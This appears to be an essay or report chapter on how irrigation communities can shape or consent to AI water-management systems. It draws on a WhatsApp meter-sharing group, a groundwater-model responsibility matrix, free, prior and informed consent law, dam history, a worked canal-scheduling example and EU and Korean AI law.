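One farmer started a WhatsApp group where members posted their daily generation figures. All their solar panels had the same capacity, so a low reading stood out. If ten farmers generate 40 units on a clear day and the eleventh generates 28, the likely cause is dust, shade or a damaged wire. If clouds cut everyone to 28 the next day, there is probably no fault. The eleventh farmer's app would show 28 on both days, so the farmer would need the neighbours' figures to tell a fault from cloudy weather.

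The nine pilot farmers, who had a registered cooperative but no app, wrote down their meter readings once a month and did not use them to look for faults. Having a formal organisation was evidently not enough without frequent, comparable data. But two small groups of men are too small a sample to show how well the method works, and Choudhury and colleagues do not report how many faults the WhatsApp group found or how much power it recovered.

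The group also did not give its members power over the scheme. They could detect a broken transformer sooner, but someone else still had to fix it. Farmers wanted clearer information about the scheme's finances, and some of those interviewed had gone to court over maintenance.

Farmers on a branch canal could compare meter readings in the same way. If one farm ran short while its neighbours got their usual flow, the fault would probably be local, and if all of them ran short, it would be upstream. Sharing readings would be more delicate than in Gujarat because they would also reveal who had taken too much water, whereas one farmer's use of sunlight leaves no less for the others. Even the solar farmers hesitated to share their figures until a few members went first.

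### A place in the matrix

Some designers of AI systems assign communities a role from the start. *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a responsibility matrix for this, a table showing who does each task, who is accountable for the result, who gives advice and who is only informed.

Communities are only informed about four of the six tasks: data quality, model development, water allocation and irrigation quotas. They advise on ecological impact and handle complaints, though the water bureau is accountable for how complaints are handled. This arrangement could mean that people help settle disputes locally, or that those with a grievance have to do the work of resolving it. Elsewhere the framework lists public deliberation among the community's duties, but no task in the matrix includes it.

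Chen and colleagues tested two neural networks, an LSTM and a Transformer, on records from 1986 to 2008 for wells along the Heihe River in north-west China. The models predicted water levels fairly accurately, but the test did not require anyone to inform, consult or listen to villagers. The part on fairness compared ways of tuning the models at a single well, so it could not show whether the predictions were worse for some villages than for others.

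Another part of the test shows what consultation might have caught. Chen and colleagues changed the amount of pumping, and the amount of water soaking into the ground, and predicted how long each well would spend below a safe level over two years. These are their results for well 28:

| Change | LSTM: days below safe level | Transformer: days below safe level |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less pumping | 186 | 80 |
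| 20% more pumping | 156 | 123 |
| 20% less water soaking in | 0 | 0 |
| 20% more water soaking in | 326 | 122 |

The LSTM predicts that heavier pumping makes the well slightly safer, and both models predict that more recharge, the water soaking into the ground, makes it much less safe. Chen and colleagues write that the risk predicted by the LSTM rises as recharge falls, but in their figures it rises with recharge. Those figures could reflect a flaw in the models or a mistake in the table.

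A farmer who draws on the aquifer could object to that table without understanding neural networks. Under the matrix, though, farmers would hear about the model and the quotas only after others had settled them. A water bureau could show that the community had more than a nominal role by publishing each objection it received, what it changed in response, and its reasons whenever it changed nothing.

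## Consent in law and in practice

A water bureau can answer every objection it receives and still carry out its original plan. Consent goes further because it lets the people affected refuse, a right few irrigators have. The most developed consent rules protect Indigenous peoples and were written with dams, mines and evictions in mind rather than software.

### Free, prior, informed, consent

The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (United Nations, 2007) sets out the standard of free, prior and informed consent. It does not define those four words, but UN bodies and development lenders interpret them in much the same way.

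- *Free*: nobody threatens, bribes or deceives the people concerned. If an official warns a village that refusing new software will cost it its canal repairs, its agreement is not free.
- *Prior*: the request comes before anyone approves the project, with enough time for the community to discuss it in its own way.
- *Informed*: people learn, in a language they understand, what the project will do, what could go wrong and who will be responsible.
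- *Consent*: they can say yes, no, or yes on certain conditions.

The right belongs to a people collectively. Under Article 18, they take part through representatives they choose themselves, so a ministry cannot pick a willing villager to sign for everyone.

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples does not make clear whether a refusal stops a project. It requires states to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent to laws and administrative measures (Article 19) and to projects that affect their land and resources, including water (Article 32). On one reading, a state must sincerely seek agreement but may go ahead without it. Stricter wording in other articles supports this reading. Article 10 provides that "no relocation shall take place" without consent, and Article 29 is similarly strict about hazardous waste. On the other reading, a refusal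 does stop the project, because seeking consent means little if a refusal changes nothing. Article 28 also entitles people to redress for land or resources that others took or damaged without their consent.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a middle position in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), requiring consent for large projects with a major impact on a people's territory and consultation for smaller ones. When the United States endorsed the Declaration in 2010, it interpreted consent as meaningful consultation that need not end in agreement. On that view, the tribes that objected to the Colorado River plan had a right to be heard but no right to stop it, unless their separate water rights gave them one. The Declaration is not a treaty, so its force depends largely on national laws and courts.

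ESS7, the standard on Indigenous Peoples in the World Bank's *Environmental and Social Framework* (2017), applies to governments that borrow for investment projects. They need the consent of affected Indigenous Peoples if a project would relocate them, harm land or natural resources they traditionally own or customarily use, or significantly affect cultural heritage central to their identity. Otherwise, governments need only consult them. If the bank cannot establish consent, it stops work on the parts of the project that affect those people. A scheduling program that cut an Indigenous village's customary water would probably need consent, while an app that only forecast rain would not.

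Under ESS7, consent means collective support, which can exist even if some individuals or groups object. The standard covers peoples with a distinct identity, institutions, language and attachment to a territory. A tail-end wheat farmer who shares his neighbours' language and customs therefore has no right of consent under ESS7 or the Declaration, however much water he loses.

Lenders also use similar terms that a villager could easily confuse. The World Bank's *Operational Policy 4.10 Indigenous Peoples*, which preceded ESS7, called for free, prior and informed *consultation* leading to broad community support. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's *Environmental and Social Framework* (2024) includes both "free, prior and informed consent" and "free, prior and informed consultation" in its list of abbreviations.

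### What happened with dams

After years of protest against large dams, the World Bank and the conservation body IUCN set up the World Commission on Dams in 1998. Its twelve members included an industry executive and a leader of the protests against dams on India's Narmada river. In *Dams and Development* (2000), the commission estimated that large dams had displaced 40 to 80 million people and found that irrigation dams had typically fallen short of their targets.

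The commission distinguished people who choose a risk, such as investors, from people who have a risk imposed on them. It wanted both groups to take part in negotiations, and wanted Indigenous and tribal peoples to give free, prior and informed consent. The tail-end wheat farmer would have had a place in the negotiations but no individual veto. But the commission had no power to bind anyone. The World Bank did not make its guidelines a condition of loans, and the governments of India and China, both major dam builders, rejected the report. Critics feared that such demanding negotiations would block dams that poor countries needed.

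Later figures suggest that documented consent remained rare. According to NomoGaia's *FPIC at the IFC* (2020), the IFC, the World Bank's private lending arm, applied its own standard on Indigenous peoples to only 29 of 2,116 projects (1.4 per cent) in eight years. At most four of the 29 had a documented consent process that communities accepted. The IFC requires consent only in certain situations, such as relocation or damage to critical cultural heritage, according to a summary by Altiorem, so four out of 29 is not a compliance rate. NomoGaia reports that projects which bypassed consent led to protests, complaints to the ombudsman and legal proceedings.

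People have sometimes stopped dams they had no legal right to refuse. In the 1970s the Philippine government planned four dams on the Chico River, partly to irrigate land downstream. The reservoirs would have flooded the homes and rice terraces of Kalinga and Bontoc villagers, who united to resist the dams. Soldiers killed Macli-ing Dulag, a Kalinga leader, in April 1980. The World Bank withdrew, and the government eventually shelved the dams. A legal procedure for refusing might have produced the same result without the killing.

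In northern Quebec, negotiation with the Cree changed what was built. The province began building dams near James Bay in the early 1970s without the consent of the Cree, who took it to court and won a treaty in 1975. In 1994 Quebec shelved another large scheme, Great Whale, after a long Cree campaign. In a 2002 agreement called the Paix des Braves, the province gave up a plan involving three rivers, and the Cree accepted a smaller project that diverted part of one of them, the Rupert. The Cree were to receive about 3.5 billion Canadian dollars over 50 years.

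The Cree nation consented to the agreement when about 70 per cent of its voters approved it. In 2006, however, most voters in three of the communities most affected by the diversion opposed it, and it went ahead anyway.

### A program that changes after the vote

An AI system can change every month after a community votes on it, whereas a dam stays about as tall as it was in the plans. Some of the AI system's effects also appear only in conditions that nobody has yet seen. Mushkani and colleagues, who argue that communities should have a right to shape AI, say it differs from city planning mainly in its opacity and continuing change.

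A hypothetical branch canal has six farms near the head and four at the tail. In a normal week it has 80 hours of flow, and each farm gets eight, which is all its crop can use. In a dry week it has 40, and each farm gets four. The village sees a scheduling program produce these turns and approves the program.

The program maximizes the total harvest. It models each farm's harvest as growing with the square root of the water that arrives, so a farm's first hour of water adds more to its harvest than its fourth. The best plan gives each farm hours in proportion to the share of its water that reaches it through the canal. At first, the program uses the same share for every farm.

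Two years later the operator retrains the program on flow records. It now estimates that only 60 per cent of the water sent to the tail end arrives, compared with all of the water sent to the head end. In a dry week, each head-end farm gets

40 / (6 + 4 × 0.6) = 4.76 hours,

or about 4 hours 46 minutes. Each tail-end farm gets 60 per cent of that, about 2 hours 51 minutes, where it used to get four hours.

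Nobody changed the objective or misled the village. Every farm still gets eight hours in normal weeks, so farmers won't notice the change until a drought. Tail-end farmers who object cannot opt out alone, because the 69 minutes they lost are now part of their neighbours' turns. The villagers might have responded to the leak by repairing the canal, but the program can only allocate hours.

ESS7 applies consent to a project's design, its expected outcomes and the arrangements for carrying it out. Each of these suggests a different answer to what the village should have consented to.

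The village could consent to a particular version of the model and vote again whenever it is retrained. This would have given farmers at the tail end a chance to object. But monthly retraining would require twelve meetings a year, and the researchers in Bangladesh recommended saving demanding procedures for problems that people find urgent. A fixed version can also produce different turns when its inputs change. If the program had taken the leakage from a sensor instead of learning it, farmers at the tail end would have lost the same 69 minutes without any retraining.

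It could consent to *limits on outcomes*, such as a rule that no farm's turn may fall below 90 per cent of the average. In the dry week the tail-end farms would then get at least 3.6 hours each and the head-end farms about 4.3, roughly half an hour less than under the retrained plan. Like other guarantees, this one is easy for farmers to check but covers only the harms people thought of. The program could still deliver the 3.6 hours at two in the morning, or a week too late for the crop. The limit is also measured in hours of flow released, and because 40 per cent of the water leaks away, the tail-end farms would receive only about 2.2 hours' worth.

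Or it could consent to *a procedure for changes*. Before switching versions, the operator might have to run the old and new ones on the last five dry seasons, publish each farm's hours and wait 30 days. The tail-end farmers could demand a meeting during that time. The comparison would have revealed the fall from 4 hours to 2 hours 51 minutes. One objection is that people would be agreeing to changes they cannot foresee. Whoever picks the test seasons also has a lot of power, because the two versions produce identical schedules in normal weeks, so a test on those weeks would show no difference.

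Combining limits with a procedure for changes seems better than voting on every version of the program. The village would vote again only if someone wanted to change the objective, the limits or the procedure. The four tail-end farms would need to approve the limits separately, because the other six could outvote them, and the old rotation would continue until both groups agreed. This is an inference from the example and the record on dams, because no trial has tested consent to a changing irrigation program.

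### What AI law adds

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of water. Canal scheduling software seems to fall outside this category under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026). Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect people or infrastructure from physical harm, which excludes software that only improves efficiency or cost. The draft also defines "supply of water" as drinking water and waste water, without mentioning irrigation. Its two examples are a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and a program that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water.

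The operator must also be an organisation that its government has designated as critical. The same software can therefore be high-risk at one waterworks and not at another, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation are not safety components. But it adds that a system counts as one if its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that could flood a village by opening the wrong gate might meet that test, even if its purpose is to save water. If it runs an irrigation canal, it would probably still fall outside "supply of water". This is less clear for a canal that also feeds a town's waterworks, and the draft guidelines have no example of one.

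None of this would have helped the tail-end farmers in the example, because the category covers failures and malfunctions, and their program worked as its designers intended.

The duties for listed systems apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, cites missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

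Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act normally requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it, but it exempts critical infrastructure, including water. The July amendments left that exemption in place. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, has the same exemption. The exemptions make sense for a pressure sensor, which doesn't decide what anyone is entitled to, but they are harder to defend for software that decides which district loses water first.

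Under Article 43 of the Act, a system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance, in its original assessment and documentation. This resembles the village's procedure for changes, except that the provider normally assesses a water system itself and does not need approval from the people affected.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also lists drinking-water production but not irrigation. Its "high-impact" category includes AI used in some decisions by public bodies, such as who qualifies for a public service, which might cover an irrigation agency's allocation software. Companies must manage risks and provide for human oversight. They must also try to assess the impact on people's fundamental rights, and water systems are not exempt from this requirement. Neither law lets a community refuse a system in ordinary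 use.

### Permission to use farm data

Farmers have somewhat more power over their data. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a company that holds non-personal data from a connected device, such as a soil sensor, may use it only under a contract with the device's user. Information about identifiable people is protected by the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. Consent under this law must be freely given, and people can withdraw it, but a public irrigation agency can often rely on its legal duties instead of asking. In the United States, farm organisations and technology companies agreed in 2014 on voluntary principles that treat farmers as the owners of information from their farms and call for explicit consent, usually in a contract.

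A contract protects only the person who signs it. If an irrigation district owns the meter at a farm's gate, the district is probably the "user" under the Data Act, although the readings measure the farmer's water. Signing a long contract is also a poor form of consent when a farmer must accept all the terms to get any water.

One farmer's refusal to share water data may not keep it private. Suppose a gauge shows that 5,000 cubic metres entered a branch canal with ten farms. Nine farmers share their meter readings, which add up to 4,400, and the operator estimates that 100 leaked away. The tenth farmer must have used about 500. That farmer must also still follow the schedule, which may be worse if the program has to guess what the farm needs.

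An association could therefore decide as a group how the data may be used, for example by allowing leak detection but forbidding sale to seed companies. Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples already recognises a collective right to control traditional knowledge, including knowledge about seeds and plants. One farmer's permission to record an interview may not be enough if the recording contains knowledge that belongs to the whole community.

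### When a refusal harms people downstream

Communities have a good case for a veto. Governments have often taken land and water from people too weak to resist, then paid them late or not at all. A group that can refuse will accept only an offer it prefers to the status quo, as the Cree did in 2002. A veto also makes planners find out what a loss means to the people who will bear it, since too low an estimate will lead to a refusal. And some losses, such as a flooded burial ground, are permanent, while a downstream city can often find water elsewhere.

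The case against giving an upstream village a veto is that the people downstream did not choose to depend on it. Its refusal could leave a town without drinking water, and the town's residents may be poorer than the villagers. The residents also have rights, and Article 46 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples allows limits on the rights it sets out if the law provides for them and they are strictly necessary to respect the rights of others.

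Vetoes can also block bargains that would benefit everyone. Suppose a new release schedule would cost five upstream villages 5 each and bring the towns downstream 50. The villages lose 25 in total, so if they negotiate together, any payment between 25 and 50 leaves both sides better off. If each village has its own veto and holds out for 12, the total demand is 60, which is more than the towns would gain, and the deal fails. Giving all five a single shared veto makes agreement easier, but four of them could then accept a deal that ruins the fifth.

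The strength of a veto should probably depend on what each side would lose. A community should be able to refuse a plan that takes its homes or its basic water supply. If the people downstream only want a larger harvest, they can pay for the water or do without. If they would otherwise lack drinking water, the refusal should not be final. But before the government takes the water, it should have to convince a court or another independent body that no less harmful option exists, and pay compensation.

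There is usually time to seek consent for scheduling software, because the old rotation can continue while people argue. In an emergency, an agency could impose a new schedule for one season. The old schedule would then return automatically unless the village agreed to keep the new one.
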